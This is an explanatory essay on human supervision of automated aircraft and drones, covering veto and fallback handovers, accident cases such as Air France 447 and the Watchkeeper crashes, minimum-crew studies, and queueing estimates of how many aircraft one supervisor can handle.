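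These are all laboratory results, mostly from people who were not pilots, and the simulated automation failed far more often than certified equipment would, so the percentages should not go directly into a safety case. Trained pilots may do better, but they also have to stay alert for failures that some will never see in their careers.

Airline experience shows that training does not remove the problem. The 2013 flight deck automation report, cited by Prinzel and colleagues, found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, describes a more recent case. After a Boeing 737 flew a go-around at London Stansted in March 2024, the co-pilot handed control to the commander, who did not realise that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off. The aircraft descended about 550 feet before the crew noticed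 and corrected it. A pilot on the loop has to know at every moment whether the automation is acting, and a second person in the cockpit does not guarantee that.

### Poor passive monitors

Neogi and colleagues object to the conclusion that humans are bad at monitoring. They trace the idea to a 1951 report on air traffic control by Paul Fitts and others, and point out that it describes humans as poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. Designers should therefore ask whether a monitoring failure comes from a limit of human attention that no design can change, or from a task and display that do not suit the way people think.

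The classic experiments give this argument some support. Mackworth's observers did not show the usual decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the flying and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, people caught the automation's failures efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. Endsley and Kiris found that people lost less awareness when they kept some control.

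Keeping a pilot busy has limits. Mackworth's observers had only one task and their attention still declined, while the volunteers with two extra tasks neglected the gauges. An unrelated job, such as answering messages from customers, could keep a remote pilot awake but draw attention away from the aircraft. Work that requires the pilot to look at the flight is more useful. The station could prompt the pilot to choose an alternate every 20 minutes before showing the automation's choice. The pilot would then already have an opinion when an emergency came, and a disagreement would indicate a possible error by either the pilot or the automation.

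Prinzel and colleagues recommend making status indicators prominent, keeping behaviour consistent across automated systems, and designing technology that keeps the user informed and engaged. These measures are reasonable, but improving the pilot's attention cannot supply missing information or add time to intervene when there is too little.

### Authority, responsibility and the delivery drones

In a veto design, the automation has the authority to divert the aircraft, but the pilot is responsible for the outcome. Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch. Because the pilot is responsible, they have to monitor the automation, which is a task in itself. Automating a task without transferring responsibility for it may therefore reduce the pilot's workload by less than expected.

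Neogi and colleagues give the example of an automated hover mode for air taxis, which are difficult to control when changing from forward flight to vertical descent. The mode could engage by itself below a certain speed. That would spare the pilot some demanding flying, but the pilot might have to check the displays frequently to know what the aircraft was doing and whether to intervene.

The Pennsylvania State University simulation models the extra work of monitoring. In it, one of five delivery drones has a degraded battery during a day of 30 missions. The researchers varied the number of agents (human or machine) in the team, their capabilities, the number of tasks each could handle, and who had authority and responsibility for each task. Whenever one agent performed a task that another was responsible for, the program created a monitoring task for the responsible agent.

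The researchers compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring, and changed both the timing of the checks and the distribution of information across the team. For each variation, they measured how often the monitoring correctly detected the battery and how often it raised a false alarm. Several factors explain why no form was perfect:

- Timing: some tasks have to happen at a specific moment, and a check that comes too early or too late can miss the problem.
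- Workload: a busy agent postpones the check, possibly until after the vehicle has left.
- Information: the agent who is responsible may not have the data that would reveal the fault, and sending it creates more work for others.
- The standard of comparison: a check can compare the vehicle with what the operation needs or with an ideal model of how the process should go.

Suppose, for example, that a healthy vehicle uses 30% of its charge on each flight and the degraded one uses 36%. A check that flags any use above 33% catches the weak battery after one flight, but it also flags a healthy vehicle that has flown into a strong headwind. Checking only whether there is enough charge for the next flight avoids that false alarm, but it passes the weak battery until the charge is almost too low, and it must be done just before take-off.

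Even a monitor who never got bored would face all of these difficulties. Neogi and colleagues give no detection rates, so the simulation does not show how far the best arrangement was from perfect.

Neogi and colleagues also note that people notice a delayed delivery at once but usually overlook a missed check while everything is going well. Airlines deal with this through crew resource management, a set of practices for sharing work in the cockpit that explicitly requires pilots to monitor. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need something similar. In a drone control room, a rule could forbid take-off until the responsible person has recorded the battery check, so a missed check would stop the flight instead of going unnoticed.

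### The loss of Watchkeeper WK050

On 13 June 2018, a Watchkeeper with the serial number WK050 crashed near West Wales Airport at Aberporth, less than a mile from a school where pupils were holding a sports day. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the official report after a freedom of information request, with some of its contractor's technical details removed. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*, which republishes a BBC article, quotes the main findings:

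1. The drone landed beyond its planned touchdown point and veered to the right.
2. Its computer did not register the landing, and automatically aborted it as the drone approached the end of the runway.
3. The engine powered up and the drone climbed away to try again.
4. At a height of 40 feet, the pilot cut the engine.
5. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point.

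The report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its go-around, and they could have commanded another approach. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* states the opposite, that the drone would have completed the go-around if the crew had taken control. This appears to be a mistake, because it contradicts the quotation and the finding about the engine.

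The crew's intervention therefore turned a recoverable situation into a crash, but the automation had also made an error. It aborted only because it had not registered the landing. From the ground, a drone that lands long, swerves and then accelerates towards the end of the runway could easily look out of control. Cutting the engine might have been sensible while the drone was still rolling, but at 40 feet it left the drone without power and with almost no height in which to find a place to land.

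Earlier Watchkeeper crews had also overridden an automatic landing. According to UAS Vision, the crew in the 2014 crash tried to override the landing system because they feared the drone would fly into a thunderstorm. The drone fell from 10 to 15 feet after a false landing signal.

The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) concerns another crash, at Boscombe Down in November 2015. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the drone automatically aborted two landings. After discussing the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew engaged a master override to prevent a third abort. On the next approach, the drone descended to 22 feet and then nosed into the ground. The crew had taken time to consult, so haste alone does not explain harmful overrides. They also had some reason to distrust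 the system, which had aborted twice in a row and was known to give false ground-proximity reports in low cloud.

Janes reports that, after two further crashes in 2017, the ministry was criticised for not fully understanding how Watchkeeper worked and for giving its crews "a disproportionate level of complexity". A crew can judge an automatic response only if they know what it is meant to do and what their own command will change. More simulator practice with go-arounds might have helped the crew of WK050 recognise one.

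### What the stop command should do

A veto is safe only if it leaves the aircraft in a safe state. A small multirotor drone can often hover while the pilot decides what to do, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. If the pilot vetoes the automation's plan during a go-around, the safest response is usually to keep climbing and then circle at a safe height. A control labelled "stop" could trigger this response in the air and cut the engine only on the ground, but if the computer failed to register a landing, it would command a climb instead of cutting the engine.

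Many aircraft also need a separate emergency cut-out that ends the flight and is hard to operate by mistake. The AAIB's *Aeryon SkyRanger R60* (2021) describes a drone on an emergency services flight that fell about 70 feet into a pond after its pilot accidentally operated the cut-out. The pilot had six hours of flying experience, four of them on that type.

Making the cut-out harder to use also makes it harder to stop a drone that really is out of control, and the command may fail anyway. In July 2019, a prototype Alauda Airspeeder stopped responding to its pilot during a demonstration at Goodwood in England. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, the pilot activated a "kill switch" that should have ended the flight immediately, but it had no effect and the aircraft climbed. A cut-out that shares a radio link or a processor with the normal controls can fail along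 with them, so it needs its own path to the motors.

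## The human as fallback, where the automation hands over at its limits

A pilot acting as the fallback takes over when the automation reaches its limits, whereas a pilot with a veto can choose when to intervene. The fallback pilot may have been doing something else until the handover. The automation may reach a limit because a sensor fails, conditions are worse than its designers planned for, it has run out of options, or the next step needs a permission that only a person can obtain.

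### The steps of a handover

An uncrewed cargo aircraft is flying at 120 knots, or two nautical miles a minute. Its route planner can steer around single storms, but a line of storms now lies 12 miles ahead and the planner cannot find a wide enough gap. A well-designed handover would go like this:

1. Prediction: the planner calculates that the aircraft will reach the storms in six minutes and that no acceptable route remains.
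2. Alert: a tone sounds at the control station, and the display shows the time left.
3. Briefing: the display shows the storms, the routes that the planner rejected and why, the remaining fuel, and anything unusual about how the aircraft is flying.
4. Transfer: the pilot takes over the choice of route. The autopilot keeps control of altitude and speed, since nothing is wrong with either.
5. Confirmation: the pilot accepts with a deliberate action, and the station shows who now controls what. Until then, the automation keeps flying.

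If the pilot needs two minutes to understand the situation and choose a route, and the turn takes another 30 seconds, the automation has to alert the pilot at least five miles before the storms. Automation that detects a limit only when it reaches it cannot give that warning.

The briefing matters most when the automation has been compensating for a problem. In February 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. According to the NTSB, the autopilot counteracted the uneven thrust while the aircraft slowed down. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered control. Alves and colleagues warn of this kind of divergence between the automation's estimate of the aircraft's state and the crew's understanding of it.

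Confirmation guards against a different mistake, in which each side assumes that the other is flying, as in the Stansted go-around of 2024.

Automation that reaches a limit can consult the human without handing over control. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose such a design for air traffic control in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*. The automation identifies the need for help, decides whether, when and how to present the question, waits for the human to respond, and implements the solution itself.

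In one example, two aircraft will pass less than five nautical miles apart unless one of them turns. A left turn is possible, but a slight right turn is shorter and the most efficient solution. However, the right turn would bring the aircraft too close to the neighbouring controller's airspace, and the automation is not authorised to request that controller's permission. It therefore refers the question to its own controller, who has to answer while the right turn would still work.

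The automation also monitors how busy the controller is and times its question to suit, but keeps the level of detail the same so that the controller knows what to expect. Nylin and colleagues developed the design on one scripted scenario, which shows how the steps fit together but not whether real controllers would answer faster or better. The design also requires that the automation can still fly or direct the aircraft, which some failures prevent.

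### Abrupt, graded and held handovers

When the automation disconnects abruptly, the human must take control of the aircraft at once. Engineers build autopilots this way because an autopilot that continues on false data can do more harm than one that stops. However, the pilot then has to fly the aircraft and diagnose the problem at the same time.

A graded reduction removes functions in stages. The flight control computers on modern Airbus airliners have several modes, called laws. In normal law, they prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Alternate law removes some of these protections, and in direct law the control surfaces follow the pilot's stick directly. The pilot keeps as much help as the remaining sensors and computers allow, but has to know which protections have been lost.

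In a handover from a holding state, the automation first puts the aircraft into a condition that it can maintain by itself, such as a hover or a circle, and only then calls the human. This gives the human time to notice the alert, read the briefing and think.

| Aircraft | Holding state | What limits it | Failures that can rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multirotor drone | Hover | Battery charge, usually minutes | Weak battery, lost rotor, no reliable position |
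| Fixed-wing drone or cargo aircraft | Circle at a safe height | Fuel or charge | Engine failure, severe icing, loss of control |
| Air taxi that takes off vertically and cruises on wings | Circle on its wings, or a short hover | Charge, which a hover uses quickly | Battery fault, failure of the inner flight control system |
| Airliner in cruise | Level flight on autopilot | Fuel, often hours | Fire, loss of cabin pressure, loss of the autopilot |

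Holding usually works when the problem is a closed destination, a blocked landing pad or a route-planning failure, because the aircraft can still fly normally. It does not help when the failure limits how long the aircraft can stay airborne. A single-engine aircraft that has lost thrust, for example, can circle but keeps losing height. Holding also achieves little after a lost link unless the connection returns, because the human cannot take over without it.

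A hold needs a planned end as well. If a drone has enough charge to hover for ten minutes but needs four to fly home and land, it can wait for at most six. The designer has to choose a default action in case nobody has answered by then.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Human fallback is attractive because it seems to give the automation and the human the work that suits each of them. The automation handles common contingencies quickly and consistently, and the human can use judgement in rare ones that the automation's designers did not foresee or could not solve.

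In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this division makes the human less able to take over when needed. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult ones, which the operator must perform after long periods of doing little. Manual skills decline without use, and so does the ability to diagnose problems, which people develop by controlling a process and seeing the results. An operator who takes over also knows less about the current state of the process than someone already in control would.

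Better automation makes this problem worse because it gives the pilot less practice. Suppose a remote pilot's aircraft have 20 contingencies a year. If the automation handles 90% of them, the pilot practises on two real cases a year. If it handles 99%, the pilot gets one case every five years, and it is probably among the hardest. As the earlier calculation of accident rates showed, the safety case must use the pilot's success rate in the cases the automation hands over, not in all contingencies. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

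Her examples came largely from industrial process control, where operators could arrive a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for the plant before taking over. A pilot in a sudden handover has no such time. Nylin and colleagues cite two later reviews, by Baxter and colleagues (2012) and Strauch (2018), which found that many of the ironies remained unsolved. Strauch based his conclusion mainly on aviation incidents, but he also noted that aviation had become safer as knowledge of how to deal with the ironies had grown. The objection is a strong reason to doubt any safety case that assumes the human will perform as well in a rare handover as in routine flight, but it does not prove that human fallback makes flying more dangerous overall.

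### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes in detail an abrupt handover from the automation to the pilots. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at 35,000 feet. Eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

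| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The pilot flying says that he has the controls |
| 02:10:16 | 0:11 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:51 | 0:46 | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 02:11:42 | 1:37 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 02:14:28 | 4:23 | The recordings end |

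The autopilot disconnected because the computers could no longer rely on the airspeed readings. The flight controls also changed from normal to alternate law, which removed the protection against a stall. The crew received messages about the autopilot and the control law, but none about the disagreement between the airspeed readings, which had caused everything else. The speed on the captain's display had dropped abruptly, and the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times.

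As the aircraft began to roll to the right, the pilot flying corrected the roll and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, reached about 38,000 feet and stalled. The pilot flying continued to make mainly nose-up inputs, although recovery required lowering the nose. When the captain returned, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet again, but falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots formally identified the stall.

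The stall warning became misleading. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the data the warning relied on, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning returned, making it seem that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The crew had less than four and a half minutes in all, but an easy response would have been enough for only a much shorter time. The continuous stall warning began after about 46 seconds. The false airspeed readings lasted about a minute at most, and the procedure for them was to set a known nose angle and thrust. The co-pilots had not been trained to apply that procedure, or to fly the aircraft by hand, at high altitude.

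The captain's return shows how little a human fallback can contribute in the middle of an emergency. He arrived within a minute of his colleagues' first calls, but he had missed the disconnection and the climb, and he had no reason to expect the condition the instruments showed.

Most crews coped with the same handover. The BEA examined 13 earlier losses of airspeed readings on A330s and related A340s, and unintended changes in altitude stayed within about 1,000 feet. The accident is good evidence of how an abrupt handover can fail, but not of how often it does. It also suggests an alternative to complete disconnection. If the automation had held the nose angle and thrust steady while it alerted the crew to the loss of airspeed readings, it might have kept the aircraft stable while they responded, although this would have required reliable attitude data and reasonably calm air.

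### Surprise and the loss of skill

The BEA concluded that surprise played a major part in both the crew's first control inputs and their failure to understand the situation. Experiments suggest that pilots respond worse to an unexpected problem, even one they have practised.

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots faced problems such as a stall or an engine failure, both in the familiar form used in training and when they did not expect them. They responded well to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 airline pilots on recovering from a stall with and without warning.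 The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

Both samples are small. The effect could be larger in service, because pilots in a simulator half expect something to go wrong.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) examined skill loss by having 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising a failed instrument.

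Remote pilots may never touch a control stick, but they still need the skills that declined most in the experiment. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also listed handling after a transition from automated control among the weaknesses in pilots' manual flying, so pilots need to practice the handover as well as the flying that follows.

### Training, earlier warning and engagement

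Training is the most direct reply to Bainbridge. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed, the two situations the crew of Flight 447 faced. Regular hand flying and simulator sessions can replace some of the practice that automation takes away. They work best for failures an instructor can anticipate. As Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so instructors also have to teach general methods of diagnosis and include surprises in the sessions.

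Earlier warning gives the human more time but causes more false alarms, because the automation must alert the human before it is clear whether it can handle the problem itself. The burden of a false alarm depends on what the human has to do, and waking a sleeping colleague is more disruptive than looking at a screen.

Keeping the human engaged directly addresses the loss of awareness. A remote pilot could approve the general plan while the automation handles the details of the flight, much as the controller does in the design by Nylin and colleagues. In the experiment on manual skills, pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the thinking tasks. However, the main benefit of human fallback is that it frees the pilot for other work or rest. The more continuous attention a design requires, the more it reduces this benefit and the closer it comes to putting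 the human on the loop.

According to Nylin and colleagues, Strauch suggested that some of the ironies of automation may have no solution as long as a human has to take over when the automation reaches its limits. That seems too pessimistic for handovers from a long, stable hold, where the human can regain an understanding of the situation before acting. It is much more convincing for an abrupt handover with less than a minute to respond.

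### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), proposed for airliners, would use two human fallbacks in sequence. During cruise, one pilot stays at the controls while the other rests or sleeps. The autopilot flies, the pilot at the controls handles what it cannot, and the resting pilot returns if the problem is too much for one person. Manufacturers want to use the concept on long flights, which now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting.

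EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two active pilots throughout. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's literature reviews, industry interviews, large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiments compared normal and minimum-crew operations in scenarios that included bad weather, a fuel leak, an engine failure, a medical emergency and the incapacitation of the pilot flying.

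Sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking, was a central concern. Research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles. The woken pilot then still needs a briefing. European guidance already allows a pilot to take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking control. The proposed rest periods are much longer, at 120 to 150 minutes.

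Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, describe an experiment on this question in an Airbus A320 simulator. They planned for ten crews to fly two sessions each but had trouble recruiting, and five crews flew one session each. The pilots arrived at 03:00, and the rest period began at 06:30. The first officer went to sleep in the cockpit with a mask and earplugs, wearing electrodes that recorded sleep, while the captain flew alone.

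For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150-minute period and faced the same two events about 40 minutes after it ended. Their first officers had slept for an average of 99 minutes.

The crews whose first officer had been woken completed the measured actions about as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, and his captain dealt with the fire alone, with greater effort. With only three such crews and two others, the comparison could easily miss an important difference. The engine fire also came after the first officer had woken, so the experiment did not test whether a captain could wake a colleague and deal with a fire at the same time.

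Fatigue was a problem for the captains. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the rest period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep or come close to it. The early start probably contributed, but fatigue was higher while the captain was alone than before or after. A captain in this state is a weaker fallback for the autopilot, and no one else is awake to notice the problem.

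*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates a second experiment, which covered normal flight and system failures. The experiment used an A350 simulator, according to the final report. Pilots who expected a passenger's illness to get worse and woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited, which supports early handovers. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot had returned. Most participants found it hard to follow a rule that kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, especially when that pilot was the captain.

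Cruise on autopilot is an excellent holding state for a closed airport or a minor fault, but it does not help in every emergency. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Rutten and colleagues assume that a suitable aircraft would begin the emergency descent by itself, but the sleeping pilot would still have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask in as little as 15 seconds. They consider it unclear whether this is feasible. In a fire, they expect the pilot flying to give the newly woken pilot tasks immediately, despite any sleep inertia.

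They conclude that it is not currently possible to demonstrate a level of safety equivalent to that of two active pilots. Besides sleep inertia, their main reasons are:

- Incapacitation: no available instrument detects a pilot's partial or subtle incapacitation as well as a colleague in the next seat. In an earlier study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice it.
- Cross-checking: a pilot alone has to check their own decisions, and the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a second person.
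- Physical needs: healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average, but the pilot flying could not leave the seat. An urgent need could force the resting pilot to take over before recovering from sleep.

The finding that the change cannot be demonstrated to be equally safe does not mean that it is less safe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, such as those for monitoring the pilot and supporting the briefing, so the study could not take their effect into account. Still, the burden of proof is on those proposing the change, and the experiments were far too small to meet it.

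EASA had started a rulemaking task on single-pilot cruise, with a decision originally due in 2027. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency postponed the decision to 2030 in January 2025, and FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* also puts it at the end of the decade. After the study came out, EASA said that more research and new technology are needed before it can recommend going further, even to a single pilot for the whole flight, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

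EASA is now concentrating on "smart cockpit" technology that supports two pilots and monitors their alertness. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants to see before it reconsiders minimum-crew rules, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide autonomous safety backups. Under EASA's current schedule, Europe still requires two pilots in 2026 on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

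## The human over the loop, with one supervisor for many aircraft

Whereas the resting pilot on a minimum-crew airliner is a fallback for one aircraft, a human over the loop serves several at once and watches none of them continuously. The appeal is largely economic, because a small delivery drone or air taxi earns too little per flight to pay for its own pilot. The design can also spare people hours of watching aircraft that are working normally, during which attention declines. However, the supervisor can help only one aircraft at a time, so the others must be able to wait or manage without help.

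### How an aircraft asks for help

A typical request goes through these steps:

1. Routine handling: the aircraft deals with ordinary contingencies by itself, such as flying around a shower, and records what it did.
2. Exception: the automation finds no acceptable response, needs a permission that only a person can obtain, or has to choose between options whose value it cannot judge.
3. Request: the supervisor's screen shows the question, the options, the time left for an answer, and the default action.
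4. Ranking: the control station places the request among those from other aircraft.
5. Answer: the supervisor chooses, and the aircraft checks that the choice is still feasible before flying it.
6. Default: if the time runs out first, the aircraft carries out the default action and the screen shows that it has done so.

The ranking can decide whether an answer arrives in time. Suppose aircraft A, B and C ask for help in that order within a few seconds, and each request takes 4 minutes to settle. A needs an answer within 15 minutes, B within 5 and C within 10. If the supervisor works in order of arrival, the answers come after 4, 8 and 12 minutes, which is too late for B and C. If the station puts the most urgent request first, B gets an answer after 4 minutes, C after 8 and A after 12, all in time.

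When the supervisor cannot answer every request, the station has to rank them partly by how much worse each aircraft's default action would be than a good answer from the supervisor. If aircraft B gets no answer, it will circle with plenty of charge left, while aircraft C will land in a field. C should therefore come first, even though B's timer runs out sooner.

### Boeing and Wisk's multi-vehicle supervisor

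Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2022) applies this idea to electric air taxis without a pilot aboard. Boeing prepared it with several affiliates, including the air taxi developer Wisk. The aircraft would carry four to six passengers 30 to 60 nautical miles at 110 to 120 knots. A "multi-vehicle supervisor" in a fleet operations centre would be the legal pilot in command of up to three aircraft but would not fly them remotely.

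The supervisor's powers depend on what the automation is doing:

| Function | Boeing's term | Can the supervisor override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Following the planned route | Automatic | Yes, while the link works |
| Responding to a contingency, such as choosing an emergency landing zone | Autonomic (chooses from a fixed set of actions) | Yes, while the link works |
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Autonomous | No |

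Much of the work takes place before take-off. A fleet manager prepares a plan that covers the route, the expected energy use, possible contingencies and alternate landing sites. The supervisor accepts or rejects the plan, and becomes responsible for the flight by accepting it. Air traffic control also clears the whole route in advance, so the supervisor should rarely need to talk to a controller.

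If the propulsion system fails in flight, the onboard automation starts the response and notifies the supervisor, who can override it. The aircraft continuously tracks the landing sites it can reach with its remaining energy. In the rare case that it can reach no secured emergency site, it goes to the best site from an earlier survey, such as a golf course. Manoeuvres to avoid an imminent collision also start without the supervisor's approval.

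For a weather diversion, the fleet manager helps prepare a new plan, but the supervisor has to approve it before the aircraft flies it. The same supervisor is therefore in the loop for a weather diversion and over the loop for an engine failure. This division is sensible as long as weather diversions can wait for approval. Boeing also describes a safeguard for the supervisor's improvised path changes, in which the aircraft keeps a complete trajectory available in case it loses the link or its energy reaches a safety threshold.

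When one aircraft needs a supervisor's full attention, colleagues take over the other two, which requires spare capacity. Suppose ten supervisors have three aircraft each, and five aircraft under five different supervisors have emergencies at the same time. The other five supervisors would have to look after the remaining 25 aircraft, or five each, which exceeds the limit of three. A centre that plans to hand aircraft over in emergencies must either keep some supervisors below the limit or have others on standby.

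The limit of three is a design assumption, not an experimental result. Boeing calls for extensive human factors studies to show that supervision would be at least as safe as having an onboard or remote pilot, and expects supervisors to take on more aircraft later. It also suggests reducing the number of aircraft per supervisor while a supervisor is directing one on a controller's instructions. Wisk first flew its sixth-generation aircraft, the design it intends for passengers, in December 2025, but a first flight tests the aircraft and its controls rather than the supervision ratio. Evidence for the ratio would have to come from supervisors handling unexpected failures while overseeing three real or simulated aircraft.

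### Fan-out and the queue

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure of how many robots one person can manage, called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If an aircraft needs 6 minutes of attention every 5 hours, its neglect time is 294 minutes, and its fan-out is 300 / 6 = 50.

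Fifty aircraft would occupy the supervisor completely, with each request arriving just as the previous one ends. Real requests come at irregular times, so queues form with far fewer aircraft. Suppose one supervisor has 20 such aircraft, which together send four requests an hour. Each request takes 6 minutes, so the supervisor is busy for 24 minutes of every hour, or 40% of the time. The chance that at least one more request arrives during any 6-minute request is about 33%.

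The standard formula for a single queue gives the mean wait. It assumes that requests are independent of each other and that the time to settle them varies widely around the 6-minute average:

mean wait = share of time busy / (requests the supervisor could settle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

For 20 aircraft, this is 0.4 / (10 − 4) hours, or 4 minutes. If every request took exactly 6 minutes, the mean wait would be only 2 minutes. The same method gives these results for other ratios:

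| Aircraft per supervisor | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1.5 minutes | 5% |
| 20 | 40% | 4 minutes | 15% |
| 30 | 60% | 9 minutes | 31% |
| 40 | 80% | 24 minutes | 57% |
| 50 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

Going from 20 to 40 aircraft doubles the supervisor's workload but makes the mean wait six times as long. At 20 aircraft, the supervisor attends to six requests in ten immediately, and the others wait 10 minutes on average. With a 60-second time limit, as in the earlier battery example, about 36% of requests would end in the default action before the supervisor had looked at them, so the default action is a normal part of this design. This figure assumes that the supervisor still reviews each of those requests afterwards.

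Sharing a pool of aircraft can shorten the queue. If two supervisors answer requests from 40 aircraft together, each is still busy 40% of the time, but the mean wait falls from 4 minutes to just over 1, because a request waits only when both are busy. But a supervisor may know nothing about the aircraft that needs help, so a good on-screen briefing matters as much as the number of supervisors on duty. If getting up to date raises the average handling time from 6 minutes to 8, the average time from request to answer becomes about 11 minutes, compared with 10 for separate supervisors.

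In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added three such delays to the fan-out calculation: the time an operator needs to reorient and interact, the time a vehicle spends in the queue, and the time lost because the operator has not noticed that a vehicle needs help. In their simulation, these delays cut the estimated number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, and by 36% even in a highly automated system that involved the operator only for exceptions. Loss of awareness caused most of the delay. A 36% cut would reduce the fan-out in the example from 50 to 32, although the percentage would differ for another system.

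### One storm and ten requests

The queue calculation assumes that problems on different aircraft are independent, which is not true in a storm. If a storm blocks the routes of 10 of the 20 aircraft at once, and each needs a separate 6-minute decision, the supervisor, who is normally idle 60% of the time, has an hour of work. The first aircraft gets attention immediately and the last waits 54 minutes.

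If the aircraft will reach the storm in 15 minutes, the supervisor can finish decisions for only two of them, and the other eight have to fly their default actions. Halving the number of routine requests would halve the supervisor's ordinary workload but would not change this. Pooling supervisors would not help either, because two supervisors with 40 aircraft would have 20 requests to settle if the storm affected half of the fleet, and the last aircraft would still wait 54 minutes.

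A rough limit for such an event is:

aircraft per supervisor ≤ time available / (time per decision × share of aircraft affected)

A supervisor who has 30 minutes and needs 6 minutes per decision can look after ten aircraft if half of them are affected. If a satellite navigation outage affects all of them, the limit falls to five. Based on the average workload, 20 had seemed manageable. Where aircraft depend on an answer from the supervisor, the safe ratio is therefore determined by how many of them a shared cause can affect at once, not by the average workload.

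Even three aircraft can be too many for one supervisor. If a storm affects all three air taxis and each new route takes 6 minutes to approve, the third waits 12 minutes while the supervisor handles the first two. At 120 knots, it flies 24 nautical miles in that time, which is most of the length of one of the shorter flights Boeing describes.

Bad weather can affect many aircraft at once, and so can interference with satellite navigation, a sudden airspace closure, a power cut at a landing site, or a software error in every aircraft of the same type. Some problems also affect the control centre. If the network fails, all the aircraft may need help when the supervisor cannot reach any of them.

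Driverless taxis had this problem in December 2025, when a large power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which operates the taxis, said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waiting is harder for aircraft than for cars, because a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and one that hovers uses its charge quickly.

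Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, with less need for human responses. An aircraft operator could similarly improve the actions its aircraft take by default. If every aircraft can safely divert by itself, a long queue of requests to the supervisor causes inconvenience, such as passengers arriving at the wrong vertiport, but no danger.

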